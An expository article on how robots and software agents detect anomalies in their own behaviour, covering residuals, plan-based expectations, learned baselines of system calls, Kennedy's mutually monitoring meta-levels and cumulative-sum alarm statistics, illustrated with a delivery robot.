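# How an agent detects anomalies in its own behaviour and finds the faults in its models

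## What an agent compares its behaviour with, and what counts as an anomaly

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program or machine that observes its surroundings and acts on them to reach a goal. Most agents depend on models, which are stored or learned means of predicting what will happen next. Models can go wrong when a part wears out, someone rearranges the building the agent works in, or the agent meets a kind of situation its designers didn't allow for. An agent that monitors itself compares its models' predictions with what it then observes, and treats a large enough mismatch as a sign that something needs attention. Control engineers call this fault detection when it concerns a machine's components. Research on metacognition, a term from psychology for monitoring and controlling one's own thinking, applies the same idea to an agent's reasoning.

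### The delivery robot and its two models

Suppose a robot carries parcels down an office corridor. The trip normally takes 60 seconds, with a standard deviation of 5 seconds. If the times follow a bell curve, about two trips in three take between 55 and 65 seconds. One morning the trip takes 75 seconds.

The figure of 60 seconds comes from the robot's world model, its means of predicting what its surroundings will do, including how they respond to its own actions. If the wheels turn at a certain speed on a certain floor, the far door should come into range after about a minute. That prediction is the robot's expectation. The residual is the difference between the prediction and the observation:

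residual = observed − predicted = 75 − 60 = 15 seconds

How unusual a 15-second difference is depends on how much the trips usually vary. Here it is three standard deviations, which is a lot, but it would be unremarkable on a route with a standard deviation of 20 seconds.

The robot also has a self-model, a record or prediction of its own internal processing and behaviour. Suppose its route planner normally runs once at the start of a trip, and again only if somebody steps in the way. The self-model contains that pattern, and the robot can compare it with what the planner did.

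The robot's object level plans, steers and delivers, and its meta-level monitors and alters the object level. *Toward Artificial Metacognition* (Shakarian, 2026) takes this scheme from the psychologists Nelson and Narens and divides the meta-level's work into monitoring, which assesses how the object level is doing, and control, which allocates resources to it. *Distributed Meta-Management for Self-Protection and Self-Explanation* (Kennedy, 2008) describes an architecture in which the object level relies on its knowledge of the world, while the meta-level can question that knowledge. For example, the object level might predict that putting a red block on a blue one will cover the top of the blue one. The meta-level might predict that the agent will get confused, because it knows little about blocks and surfaces.

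Domberg and Schildbach (2026), in *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback*, used a learned world model that predicts the next 15 time steps. Their program later compares those predictions with the measurements and averages the absolute differences to get a residual. It computes one residual for the robot's observations and another for its reward, the score that training is meant to raise. It also keeps a running mean and standard deviation of each residual, and counts any value more than three standard deviations from the mean as a change. When Domberg and Schildbach halved the gear ratio of one randomly chosen joint in a simulated walking figure, the figure began to lose its balance, the reward residual rose, and the program started retraining. Within 10,000 steps, about two minutes of simulated time, the figure was walking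 again, though it still tripped occasionally.

### Five explanations of one late trip

The delivery robot's 75 seconds could have at least five quite different causes.

The most ordinary explanation for a slow trip is chance. If trip times follow a bell curve, about one trip in 740 takes 75 seconds or longer even when nothing is wrong, so a robot that makes 40 trips a day will have one every two or three weeks. Such trips are probably more common in real corridors, because a delay can last minutes, while the robot's top speed limits how short a trip can be.

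A component may have failed. If the sensor that registers the far door responds late, the trip took 60 seconds and only the measurement is wrong. If the drive belt slips, the trip really did take 75 seconds, because the motor turned the wheels less than it should have.

Alternatively, the world may have changed. If contractors laid carpet over the weekend, the wheels meet more resistance, and every trip will now take about 75 seconds. The friction value for this floor in the robot's world model is then wrong.

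A freshly mopped floor can produce the same 75 seconds. Suppose the world model assumes that the robot advances whenever its wheels turn, and does not represent slippery floors. This time the robot has met a situation that its model leaves out, so there is no value to correct.

Finally, the robot's own behaviour may have changed. For example, last night's software update makes the planner recalculate the route every metre, and the robot pauses each time. The corridor, floor and sensors have not changed.

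Kennedy defines an anomaly as an unexpected occurrence that may indicate a problem. All five late trips are anomalies in this sense, including the one that was late by chance, because each was unexpected and could have indicated a problem.

Novelty is narrower, covering only a kind of situation, or a lasting change, that the agent's models do not represent. Of the five causes, the carpet and the wet floor are the clear examples. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (2025) quotes a similar definition from SAIL-ON, a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA, in which novel situations violate stated or unstated assumptions in an agent's model of the external world. Under both definitions, novelty depends on the agent. New paint on the corridor walls is novel for a robot that steers by camera but may not be for one that steers by laser. *When Successful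 Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) makes novelty depend on the agent's strategy as well, counting a change as novel when it invalidates an assumption that a previously successful course of action relied on.

Drift is a gradual change in what is normal. If tyre wear adds a tenth of a second to the average trip each day, the average rises from 60 to 70 seconds in 100 days. But each day's change is only one fiftieth of a standard deviation, so no single trip shows when the problem began.

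A model deficiency is an error or omission in a model that makes its predictions wrong in some identifiable set of situations. The carpet reveals an error that affects every trip since the weekend, while the wet floor reveals an omission that affects trips that follow the cleaners. A trip that is late by chance is not evidence of a deficiency, because a model that predicts 60 seconds with a standard deviation of 5 already allows for an occasional 75-second trip.

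The slipping belt is harder to classify. The world model predicts what happens when the robot drives its motor, so the slipping makes its predictions wrong, but it may be more sensible to replace the belt than to change the model. Domberg and Schildbach's program instead learned to walk with the damaged joint. The right response depends on whether someone will repair the part.

### Why an anomaly does not prove a deficiency

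Invented but plausible numbers show how much a robot can infer from one late trip. Suppose that out of 10,000 trips, 20 take place on a wet floor that the world model leaves out, and half of those run at least 15 seconds late. Another 10 take place while the door sensor is failing, and all of them register as late. The remaining 9,970 trips are normal, and about 13 of them are late by chance, at a rate of one in 740. That makes about 33 alarms, 10 of which come from a deficiency in the world model. A late trip therefore raises the probability that the robot was on a wet floor from one in 500 to about 30 per cent. This is strong evidence, but a robot that rewrote its world model after a single late trip would still be wrong more often than not.

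Waiting for a second late trip helps with part of this. If trips are independent, both trips in a given consecutive pair will be that late by chance about once in 550,000 times. The agent in *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) applies the same reasoning to a world model made of rules. It begins to adapt when a single rule fails a set number of times in a row, or when every prediction fails over successive visits to the same state. The designer chooses the number according to how sensitive the agent should be. But repetition doesn't help the agent tell a wet floor from a broken sensor, because the lateness also repeats when a sensor is broken.

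A deficient model also need not produce a visible anomaly. Domberg and Schildbach put socks on the rear wheels of a real one-tenth-scale car to reduce its grip. Reward fell by around 20 per cent as the car slid and sometimes spun in corners, yet the averaged observation residual hardly changed. The prediction error for the car's angular velocity peaked clearly, and they think that averaging over all the variables hid this peak. A robot that monitors only an overall residual can therefore miss the model error that is harming its performance. If a model is wrong about a ramp that the robot never uses, no residual will reveal the error.

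### Anomalies in reasoning and anomalies in the world

Kennedy distinguishes two kinds of anomaly by the model each contradicts. In the first, events in the world look normal but the agent's reasoning does not follow its proper pattern. For example, the agent may dwell on irrelevant details because competing goals distract it. In the second, the world model's prediction does not match reality.

The planner that recalculates at every metre belongs to the first kind, and it shows why the self-model is useful. If the recalculations are quick and the robot still arrives in 62 seconds, the trip time would not raise an alarm, but a comparison with the planner's usual pattern would raise one immediately. The self-model can also be deficient. If the building's managers give the robot a longer route with more turns, extra planning is the correct response, but a self-model learned on the old corridor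 will misclassify it as a fault. Kennedy accepts that the meta-level depends on its knowledge of the object level, just as the object level depends on its knowledge of the world. Her answer is a system whose meta-levels monitor each other, which requires a record of the meta-levels' normal behaviour too.

Kennedy's example of a mismatch with the world is a robot that tries to lift a teacup. Its world model predicts an easy lift because teacups are light, but this one sticks to the table. The robot may conclude that it does not know enough about the situation and examine the surface of the table or the cup. Kennedy assigns this step to the meta-level because the agent is assessing whether its present knowledge is sufficient. She adds that diagnosis must determine whether the agent needs to learn anything new or the mismatch has another source, such as a failed component that interprets sensor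 readings.

The teacup is an example of a problem that Kennedy had posed ten years earlier in *A conceptual foundation for autonomous learning in unforeseen situations* (1998). She calls a situation unforeseen when the agent's internal representation of the world did not account for it, and argues that the agent can still detect it through anomalous sensor measurements. The agent must first notice that the situation is new instead of wrongly assigning it to an existing category. It must then form new concepts, so that a similar situation is no longer anomalous the next time.

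The first of these is easy to get wrong on the mopped floor. The delivery robot already has a category for late trips, "crowded corridor", whose remedy is to slow down and wait for people to clear. If it puts the wet floor in that category, it has an explanation for the 75 seconds and no reason to look further. It will also keep expecting to stop within its usual distance, which it cannot do on a wet floor. A second measurement that does not fit the old category, such as wheels turning faster than the robot advances, would reveal the mistake. Besides a label for the day's readings, the new concept "slippery floor" then needs its own predictions about acceleration and braking that hold on other wet floors.

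In the 1998 paper, Kennedy treats a large difference between expectation and reality as the sign that the agent needs a new concept. Her later remark about failed components is a necessary correction, because a dead sensor can produce as large a difference as a new kind of floor.

### From noticing to repairing

In *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents*, Pat Langley (2019) describes an agent that performs acceptably in a range of environments until sudden, unannounced changes degrade its performance. From limited experience, the agent must find out when the changes occurred and what revised knowledge will restore its performance. Langley divides the work among four elements. One performs the task, a second monitors for anomalies in the environment and in the agent's own behaviour, a third diagnoses their causes, and a fourth repairs the knowledge responsible.

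His example is an underwater vehicle that starts to veer to the right. The cause could be a cross current or a misaligned propeller. A current requires a controller that takes currents into account, while a misaligned propeller requires a new model of the propeller, so the vehicle needs a diagnosis to choose between them. Langley wrote in 2019 that researchers had studied each of these abilities separately but had not combined them. Domberg and Schildbach's program combines three of them but leaves out diagnosis, since every alarm starts the same retraining of the world model and of the policy that selects actions. Retraining was enough for a damaged joint and for socks on the wheels, but it would be a poor response to a broken sensor, because the program would learn to predict the false readings.

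The experimental evidence for agents that monitor their own reasoning is limited. A 2025 systematic review searched 16 databases for architectures that record and inspect traces of their own processing, and found 101 reports on 35 of them. Only six of the architectures, about 17 per cent, had been tested quantitatively for that ability. Five did better with it than without it. The sixth generally did worse, except when the experimenters randomised or shrank the problems. None of these tests compared one architecture with another, and most experiments took place in small simulated worlds. In the only experiment in the physical world, a robot played games about as difficult as tic-tac-toe. The review left out systems that monitor only their actions, so its findings are not evidence against ordinary fault detection, which has a long record in engineering. In 2026, Shakarian still listed datasets,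 benchmarks and evaluation among the things that artificial metacognition needs.

The delivery robot's tasks come in a fixed order. It needs a record of normal trips and normal processing before it can test for anomalies. After an alarm, it has to find the deficient model, deal with any side effects of its actions, and decide which model to use from then on. All of this is harder in the robot's first week, when it is still learning what a normal trip looks like.

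## Building a record of normal behaviour

The robot can tell that a 75-second trip is late only by comparing it with other trips. Its baseline, the record of its normal behaviour, can include much more than trip times. A fault that affects none of the recorded quantities will go unnoticed, however good the test is.

### What a robot can record

The simplest record contains the outcomes of the agent's actions in the world, which for the delivery robot are trip times, deliveries and collisions. The robot's owners care about these outcomes, and new carpet, a slipping belt or a slow planner will sooner or later raise the average trip time. But the rise won't show which of them is responsible. Outcomes also don't reveal faults that haven't yet affected them, such as the planner's needless but quick recalculations.

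An internal trace shows those recalculations. The trace is a chronological log of the steps the robot's software carried out, such as locating itself, planning and driving. It is less useful on a wet floor, where the software may run its usual steps while the wheels slip. A log of step names also omits the values the steps used, so the trace looks normal if the planner runs once, at the usual time, but reads last year's map.

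The robot can also record its use of resources, such as battery charge, memory and computing time. Carpet makes the motor work harder and drains the battery faster, while a door sensor that responds late has almost no effect on the battery. A record of charge can therefore distinguish a trip slowed by carpet from one slowed by the sensor, even if both took 75 seconds. *Is Everything Going According to Plan?* (Muñoz-Avila, Dannenhauer and Reifsnyder, 2019) describes agents that work out in advance how much of a resource should remain. If the fuel level lies between l and u, and a journey of distance d uses f(d), the level afterwards should lie between l − f(d) and u − f(d). A robot that sets out with 78 to 82 per cent of its charge, on a trip that uses 3 percentage points, should arrive with 75 to 79 per cent. Arriving with 70 per cent is a discrepancy even if the trip took 60 seconds. A normal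 total can still hide a fault, though, because a light parcel can offset the extra charge that a stiff wheel bearing uses.

### Expectations that come from the plan

An agent that plans its actions has already predicted what each should achieve, so it can check those predictions from its first day, without a record of past trips. The computer scientist Dustin Dannenhauer and his co-authors studied how much of the plan such an agent should check. Their agents use goal-driven autonomy, a design in which an agent that finds a discrepancy looks for an explanation and may then change its goal. *Expectations for agents with goal-driven autonomy* (Dannenhauer, Muñoz-Avila and Cox, 2020) gives the example of a naval convoy whose escort sights an unknown vessel. The convoy can turn back or wait while the escort investigates.

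In this work an action *a* has preconditions, pre(*a*), facts that it makes true, add(*a*), and facts that it makes false, del(*a*). Suppose the delivery robot plans to unlock the mailroom cupboard, load the parcel, open the corridor door, drive through it and hand over the parcel. It has just opened the door. What it checks now depends on the kind of expectation it uses:

| Kind of expectation | Where it comes from | What the robot checks once the door is open |
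|---|---|---|
| Immediate | Effects of the last action and preconditions of the next | Door open |
| State | Everything the robot knew at the start, updated for each action so far | Door open, parcel aboard, cupboard unlocked, and unrelated facts such as the position of a chair in a side office |
| Informed | Accumulated effects of the actions so far | Door open, parcel aboard, cupboard unlocked |
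| Goal regression | What the remaining actions need in order to reach the goal | Door open, parcel aboard |

State and informed expectations use the same update after each action:

s<sub>i</sub> = (s<sub>i−1</sub> − del(a<sub>i</sub>)) ∪ add(a<sub>i</sub>)

A state expectation starts from everything the agent knows about the world. An informed expectation starts from an empty set, so it only ever contains facts that the agent's own actions brought about. Goal regression starts from the goal and works backwards through the plan:

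r<sub>i−1</sub> = (r<sub>i</sub> − add(a<sub>i</sub>)) ∪ pre(a<sub>i</sub>)

To hand over the parcel, the robot must have it aboard and be at the far end of the corridor. Driving through the door takes the robot there, but only if the door is open. The facts left to check are "door open" and "parcel aboard".

If a passer-by takes the parcel while the door is opening, a robot with immediate expectations drives down the whole corridor before it notices. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues describe the same failure with a beacon that an opponent turns off after the agent has turned it on. With state expectations, the robot would notice the theft, but it would also raise an alarm when somebody moves the chair. With informed expectations, it ignores the chair but still raises an alarm when somebody locks the cupboard, which no longer matters to this delivery. With goal regression, it ignores the cupboard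 as well, and no smaller set of checks would guarantee that the rest of the plan can succeed. Checking less becomes a weakness when the plan changes. If the robot has loaded the wrong parcel, for example, it must return to a cupboard that it stopped checking. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues also describe "Goldilocks" expectations, a compromise for an agent that has a plan but no explicit goal. The agent treats the accumulated effects of the whole plan as the goal and works backwards from them.

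Dannenhauer and colleagues compared several of these kinds of expectations in Marsworld, a simulated landscape where an agent sends a signal by activating enough beacons, fires or flares. The agent can sense neighbouring squares without penalty, but each check farther away carries a penalty of one unit. They ran 1,000 random scenarios in which beacons, fires and flares had a 20 per cent chance of failing at every action. Agents with immediate expectations missed most of their goals because they stopped when they wrongly believed that enough beacons were on. Agents with informed expectations reached every goal. Agents that kept checking everything they had ever seen also reached every goal, but with far higher sensing penalties.

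Checking less often can reduce sensing further. In a second experiment, the agents confirmed the goal before stopping, and all of them reached it. In Marsworld, informed checks after every action used 9.6 per cent of the maximum possible sensing, and checks after every fifth action used 3.2 per cent. Agents that left the informed checks until the goal seemed complete used 15.1 per cent, because they could then find that part of the goal no longer held and have to carry on. Five actions was also the best interval in a simulated block-building game. It is not a general rule, because the experimenters chose how fast both worlds changed, and they expect a faster-changing world to need more frequent checks.

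A plan is a limited source of expectations in other ways. It includes the expectation that the robot will reach the far end, but not that this will take 60 seconds, give or take 5, unless someone has added timings to the model of the action. It also leaves out anything the model leaves out, such as slippery floors.

### Expectations about the agent's own reasoning

Dannenhauer's earlier *Self Monitoring, Goal Driven Autonomy Agents* set out to extend expectations from the world to the agent's own planning and reasoning. *Computational Metacognition* (Cox, Mohammad and colleagues, 2021) shows how this works in an agent architecture called MIDCA. It treats each reasoning step as an action that changes the agent's memory instead of the world. An expectation consists of the memory before the step, the step itself and the memory after it. For example, memory should contain a goal before planning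 starts and a plan after planning finishes. If there is no plan, something has gone wrong in the reasoning.

MIDCA keeps a trace in which memory states and reasoning steps alternate. Each memory state holds the current goal, the list of goals, the current plan, the model of the world, any discrepancies, any explanations, and the last action in the world. The meta-level searches this trace for steps that did not have the expected result.

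Cox and colleagues give the example of a gardening agent that sprays herbicide on invasive plants and finds that the native plants next to them have died. The agent's model of spraying includes no effect on neighbouring plants. The dead plants are an ordinary discrepancy, and the agent tries to explain them. When it fails, the trace contains a discrepancy before the explaining step and no explanation after it, which contradicts an expectation about reasoning. The agent now has evidence that its knowledge is inadequate. If it had seen another gardener spraying the native plants, it would have had an explanation, and the meta-level would have found nothing wrong.

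This check only establishes that an explanation exists. When the delivery robot is late on the wet floor and attributes the delay to a crowded corridor, it passes the check even though its explanation is false.

An expectation such as "a discrepancy should lead to an explanation" applies equally to a gardener, a car and a delivery robot. But a human expert has to write it, and Muñoz-Avila and colleagues list learning such expectations as future work.

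### Learning normal behaviour from examples

*A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues, 1996) describes a method for learning what is normal for an ordinary computer program without an expert's rules. The aim was to detect intruders by a change in the program's behaviour, much as an immune system distinguishes the body's own cells from foreign ones. The method records system calls, which are the requests a program makes to the operating system, for example to open a file. The complete sequence of calls is likely to differ from one run to the next, but short stretches recur because most of the program's code is fixed and makes its calls at fixed places. The method therefore stores which calls follow each call within a short distance.

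The same method works on the delivery robot's trace. Suppose a normal trip produces this log:

locate, plan, drive, locate, drive, locate, drive, dock

For each step, the robot stores the steps that came one place later and two places later:

| Step | One place later | Two places later |
|---|---|---|
| locate | plan, drive | drive, locate, dock |
| plan | drive | locate |
| drive | locate, dock | drive |

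After the software update, the planner runs before every stretch of driving:

locate, plan, drive, locate, plan, drive, locate, plan, drive, dock

Every pair of neighbouring steps in this log is already in the table. But the table has no entry for "plan" two places after "drive", which occurs twice in the log, or for "dock" two places after "plan", which occurs once. A log of L steps with a maximum distance of k has k(L − (k + 1)/2) pairs to check, which here is 2 × (10 − 1.5) = 17. Three unseen pairs out of 17 give a mismatch rate of 18 per cent. In Forrest and colleagues' example, which uses a maximum distance of three, changing one call in a sequence of eight produces 4 mismatches out of a possible 18.

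The result depends heavily on which trips the baseline includes. Suppose it also includes a trip on which somebody stepped in the way and the planner ran a second time. The baseline then contains "plan" two places after "drive", so the updated planner causes only one mismatch. If the baseline also includes a trip on which somebody stepped in the way on the last metre, the updated planner causes no mismatches. The method stores whether a pair has ever occurred but not how often, so it can't distinguish replanning at every metre from replanning once for a pedestrian. Forrest and colleagues suggest a criterion based on expected frequencies as a possible refinement. For the robot, counting how many times the planner runs on each trip would be enough.

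They tested the method mainly on sendmail, a program that delivers email. They wrote 112 test messages to cover as many normal variations as possible, including long messages, forwarded mail and bounced mail. These produced over 1.5 million system calls but only about 1,500 entries in the database, and almost no new entries appeared after the first 3,000 calls. Searching such a small record takes little computation, and many possible sequences fall outside it and would count as abnormal.

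Forrest and colleagues then ran real attacks. With sequences of 11 calls, an attack that overflowed sendmail's memory with a very long error message had mismatch rates between 1.7 and 5.3 per cent in four runs. An attack that exploited an old email alias to modify files reached only 0.3 per cent. A forwarding loop, an accident in which two accounts keep sending the same mail back to each other, reached 2.3 per cent. The mismatch rate therefore measures how far behaviour departs from the record, but is a poor guide to harm.

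The experiments do not establish the false alarm rate. Normal sendmail runs had no mismatches, but Forrest and colleagues had added every mismatch from their normal messages to the database as they built it. They had not yet tested the method on a mail server in regular use. They expected the method to miss an intruder who logs in with a stolen password, or who takes a file just before the program restricts access to it, because the program makes its normal calls in both cases. The database ignores the timing of calls and the values passed with them, and it cannot adapt when normal behaviour changes.

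Stored sequences are also little help in a situation the robot has not recorded, but a learned predictive model can still predict what should happen. If the model has learned from trips with parcels of 2 and 6 kilograms, it can estimate how long a trip with a 4-kilogram parcel should take, and the robot can use the residual to detect an anomaly. Domberg and Schildbach's program uses a world model of this kind.

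### The Treasure system

*Autonomous Recovery from Hostile Code Insertion using Distributed Reflection* (Kennedy and Sloman, 2003) combines a learned internal trace with a check on outcomes. In its test world, Treasure, a simulated vehicle collects treasure, avoids ditches and recharges its energy supply. The treasure gradually loses value, and the system "dies" if the total value falls below a minimum. Kennedy and Sloman inserted faults into the vehicle's software, including one kind that makes the vehicle fail to see a nearby ditch.

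The software consists of rules, each with a condition and an action, such as "if a ditch is close, turn away". Each module for sensing, perception, reasoning or acting has its own rules. A rule fires when its condition holds, and the meta-level can read a log of the rules that fired recently.

The system first runs in a protected environment where no attacks occur. The meta-level observes which patterns of rule firing accompany which activities and stores them as its self-model. Kennedy calls this self-familiarisation. The method assumes that the system will later behave much as it did in the protected environment, which may not be true.

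In normal operation, the meta-level compares the recent log with those patterns. It decides that a set of rules has failed only when the log contains an unfamiliar pattern and the state of the world has also become unexpectedly worse. It then replaces the faulty component with a trusted backup copy.

Requiring both signs prevents many unnecessary repairs. On the wet floor, the delivery robot is late but its trace looks normal, so it leaves its software alone. New software would not have helped. If each sign appears by chance on one trip in 50, and the two are independent, they coincide on only one trip in 2,500. In practice, though, they will often have a common cause. A stack of boxes that blocks half the corridor can delay the trip and also make the planner behave in a way the robot has never recorded. The robot would then replace a working planner with an identical copy.

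Waiting for visible harm also has drawbacks. The planner that recalculates at every metre would stay in use as long as the robot arrived on time. A tampered component could escape the test altogether if it did its damage slowly, or if it made wrong decisions while firing its rules in the usual pattern.

Kennedy and Sloman report that the system recovered from certain kinds of hostile code that caused it to make wrong decisions, even when some of its self-monitoring components were not working. Restoring a backup can fix a component that someone has altered, but it can't fix a mistake in the original design, because the backup contains the same mistake. Kennedy accepts that in many cases the agent will have to explain the cause of a failure before it can plan a suitable repair.

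### Who checks the monitor?

The meta-level is software too, so an attacker can alter it or stop it from running. Its self-model may also be flawed. A second meta-level could check the first, but the second would need a third to check it, and so on without end.

In Kennedy's scheme of mutual monitoring, two meta-levels, M1 and M2, are enough. They monitor each other as well as the object level, so every component has a monitor. The meta-levels must run at the same time. If they took turns, a component that did not hand over control could keep every later monitor from running.

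The record that each meta-level needs of the other's normal behaviour is awkward to collect. A monitor's most important work is detecting and repairing faults, which it never does in an environment without faults. Kennedy therefore divided the training into three phases:

1. Both meta-levels observe the object level in the protected environment and learn its normal patterns.
2. The experimenter allows attacks on the object level only. While M1 detects and repairs the damage, M2 records the trace of M1's work. Then they exchange roles.
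3. The experimenter allows attacks on any component. If M1 fails, M2 detects the failure by comparison with the patterns it learned in the second phase, and repairs M1.

In the last phase, a meta-level has to recognise normal behaviour that it has never observed. M2 has observed M1 repairing the object level but never repairing another meta-level. Kennedy assumes that the two kinds of repair look similar, and makes this more plausible by using the same rules for both.

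Mutual monitoring can also produce a dispute. Suppose M1 reports an error in the object level's route calculation, M2 reports that the calculation was correct, and each reports that the other is faulty. Each then has a reason to replace the other, and with one vote each, neither has a majority.

When the monitors are merely mistaken, Kennedy proposes that the first to decide on an action should broadcast its decision and block the others until the action has made some progress. This stops them from undoing each other's repairs, but if M1 contains hostile code and acts first, it can disable the healthy M2. For hostile code, Kennedy uses majority voting, an established technique in fault-tolerant computing. She extended the training to three meta-levels, each monitoring the other two, so that two healthy monitors can outvote a faulty one. The voting procedure then becomes part of the normal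 behaviour that every monitor has to learn.

### When the monitors share a blind spot

Voting works best when monitors make mistakes independently. If each of three monitors wrongly reports a healthy component as faulty on one check in 100, and their errors are independent, two or more will be wrong together about once in 3,400 checks. But if one in ten of each monitor's errors comes from a gap in training that all three share, the majority will be wrong at least once in 1,000 checks, more than three times as often. If all their errors come from shared gaps, voting among the three is no more accurate than using one monitor.

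Monitors that learned from the same protected runs will share gaps. If those runs never included a blocked corridor, every monitor will flag the robot's response to one as abnormal and vote to replace the planner. All monitors that compare only firing patterns will also miss an attack that changes the values the rules work on but not the order in which the rules fire.

Kennedy recognises part of this problem. She argues that M2 needs a different kind of model from M1, because otherwise it has no basis for checking M1's conclusions. For example, M1 might compare patterns of rule firing while M2 compares successive snapshots of the agent's short-term memory. The snapshots would expose some attacks that leave the firing order unchanged, but they would not supply examples of a blocked corridor if neither monitor had ever observed one. Training the monitors on different sets of trips would reduce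 the overlap, but they would probably give conflicting results about healthy behaviour more often, and the system would have to resolve them.

The evidence that the scheme works comes from a small simulated world with artificial faults. The implementation was also simpler than the architecture Kennedy later described, because its object levels were identical copies. Training three monitors with majority voting succeeded in that world, but Kennedy calls the same task a significant challenge for large real-world systems. She trained the monitors one after another, whereas she expects that a large system would have to train them in parallel. Each monitor would then learn what is normal for the others while they were still learning.

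## Detecting a departure from the record

The delivery robot has a baseline of 60 seconds and a standard deviation of 5, but it still needs a limit on how large a residual can be before it raises an alarm. Raising the limit reduces false alarms on normal trips but delays the discovery of real changes.

### Judging one trip at a time

The usual starting point is the standardised residual, z, which expresses the residual in standard deviations:

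z = (observed − predicted) / standard deviation

The 75-second trip has z = 3. If a trip normally uses 3 percentage points of battery charge, with a standard deviation of 0.5, a trip that uses 4.5 points also has z = 3. The robot can therefore apply the same limit on z to trip time and battery use.

A common limit in factory quality control is three standard deviations either side of the mean. The robot would then raise an alarm for any trip shorter than 45 seconds or longer than 75. If trip times follow a bell curve, 0.27 per cent of normal trips fall outside these limits. SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)*, a guide from a maker of statistical software, gives the average gap between false alarms as 370.4 observations. At 40 trips a day, the robot would have a false alarm about every nine days on average. The gaps vary a lot, and half of them are shorter than about 257 trips.

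This rule finds large changes quickly but small ones slowly. Suppose a thin new carpet adds 5 seconds, one standard deviation, to every trip. The average is now 65 seconds, so a trip has to be two standard deviations slower than the new average to pass the 75-second limit. About 2.3 per cent of trips are that slow, so the robot takes 44 trips on average to raise an alarm. SigmaXL's *Shewhart ARL* gives 43.89 for the same case.

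Lowering the limit to two standard deviations cuts the delay to about six trips, but the robot then has nearly two false alarms a day. Another remedy is to add pattern rules, such as an alarm when nine trips in a row are slower than average. With eight such rules, SigmaXL found a delay of about 9.7 observations for the same small shift, but the gap between false alarms shrank from 370 observations to about 88.

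### Adding up small residuals

The single-trip rule discards information. A 66-second trip is unremarkable, but ten trips that average 66 seconds are not, and the rule treats each of them as if the other nine had not happened. The cumulative sum, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, keeps a running total instead:

S<sub>t</sub> = max(0, S<sub>t−1</sub> + z<sub>t</sub> − k)

After each trip, the robot adds the standardised residual, z, to the previous total and subtracts a fixed allowance, k. If the result is negative, it resets the total to zero. It raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold, h. On normal trips z averages zero, so subtracting k tends to bring the total back down. After the carpet arrives, z averages 1, and with k = 0.5 the total grows by about half a unit per trip.

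Here are ten invented trips on the new carpet, with k = 0.5 and h = 5:

| Trip | Time (seconds) | z | z − k | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 61 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 70 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 64 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 68 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| 6 | 59 | −0.2 | −0.7 | 2.6 |
| 7 | 69 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 3.9 |
| 8 | 63 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 4.0 |
| 9 | 67 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 4.9 |
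| 10 | 66 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 5.6 |

The robot raises an alarm after the tenth trip, although none of the ten took longer than 70 seconds.

The allowance has a statistical justification. Suppose the average has either stayed at 60 seconds or risen by δ standard deviations. For bell curves, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of a given trip under these two hypotheses is

ln [p(z | slower) / p(z | normal)] = δ(z − δ/2)

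With δ = 1 this equals z − 0.5, which is what the robot adds after each trip. The total therefore measures the evidence for a slowdown gathered since the last reset. When it reaches 5, the trip times since that reset are e<sup>5</sup> (about 148) times as probable if the average is 65 seconds as they are if it is 60. Bourazas (2026) explains in *Statistical Process Control* that setting k to half the shift gives the shortest average delay in detecting that shift among all charts with the same average gap between false alarms.

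To detect faster trips as well, the robot keeps a second total that adds −z instead of z. According to tables published by the software company SAS, this two-sided version with k = 0.5 and h = 5 takes 10.38 trips on average to detect a shift of one standard deviation, and gives a false alarm every 465.44 trips on average. The cumulative sum therefore detects this carpet four times as fast as the single-trip rule, with fewer false alarms. A robot that looked only for slower trips would have half as many false alarms, one every 931 trips, but it would not notice if a fault made it skip a safety stop and arrive early.

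The advantage depends on the size of the change. In this table, the figures for the single-trip rule follow from the bell curve, and those for the cumulative sum come from SAS:

| Lasting slowdown | Single-trip rule: average trips to an alarm | Cumulative sum: average trips to an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarms) | 370 | 465 |
| 2.5 seconds | 155 | 38 |
| 5 seconds | 44 | 10 |
| 10 seconds | 6.3 | 4.0 |
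| 15 seconds | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 20 seconds | 1.2 | 2.0 |

For a slowdown of 15 seconds or more, the single-trip rule is slightly faster. A robot can run both rules, but it will then get the false alarms from both. The cumulative sum is also better suited to the worn tyres that add a tenth of a second a day. After 25 days the average has risen by 2.5 seconds. The cumulative sum detects a shift of that size in about one day's trips, compared with almost four days for the single-trip rule.

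All these figures assume that trips are independent, that their times follow a bell curve, and that the robot knows the true average and standard deviation. The first two assumptions fail in real corridors. If the corridor is busy from noon to one, several slow trips come in a row and the total can pass 5 every lunchtime. The robot can avoid this by using a separate expected time for each hour. If a colleague stops the robot to talk, that trip can take 90 seconds (z = 6), which raises the total from zero to 5.5. Designers sometimes cap z, say at 3, so that no trip can cause an alarm by itself.

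### Why most alarms can be false

A false alarm rate of 0.27 per cent sounds low, but its effect depends on how rare real faults are. Suppose the robot makes 10,000 checks, and a real fault is present at just one of them. The normal checks produce about 27 false alarms. If the rule catches the fault 90 per cent of the time, it adds 0.9 of a real alarm on average, so only about 3 per cent of alarms are real. In general, if a share p of checks involve a fault, the rule catches a share d of those, and f is the false alarm rate, then

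share of alarms that are real = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

In the earlier wet-floor example, about 30 per cent of alarms came from a deficiency in the world model, because wet floors affected 20 trips in 10,000. The rule for raising an alarm was almost the same.

Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01 per cent would raise the share of alarms that are real from 3 to 47 per cent, if the rule still caught the fault 90 per cent of the time. But when the robot tests single trips, the lower rate requires a limit of 3.9 standard deviations instead of 3. A fault would then have to add about 26 seconds to a trip, instead of 21, for the robot to catch it 90 per cent of the time.

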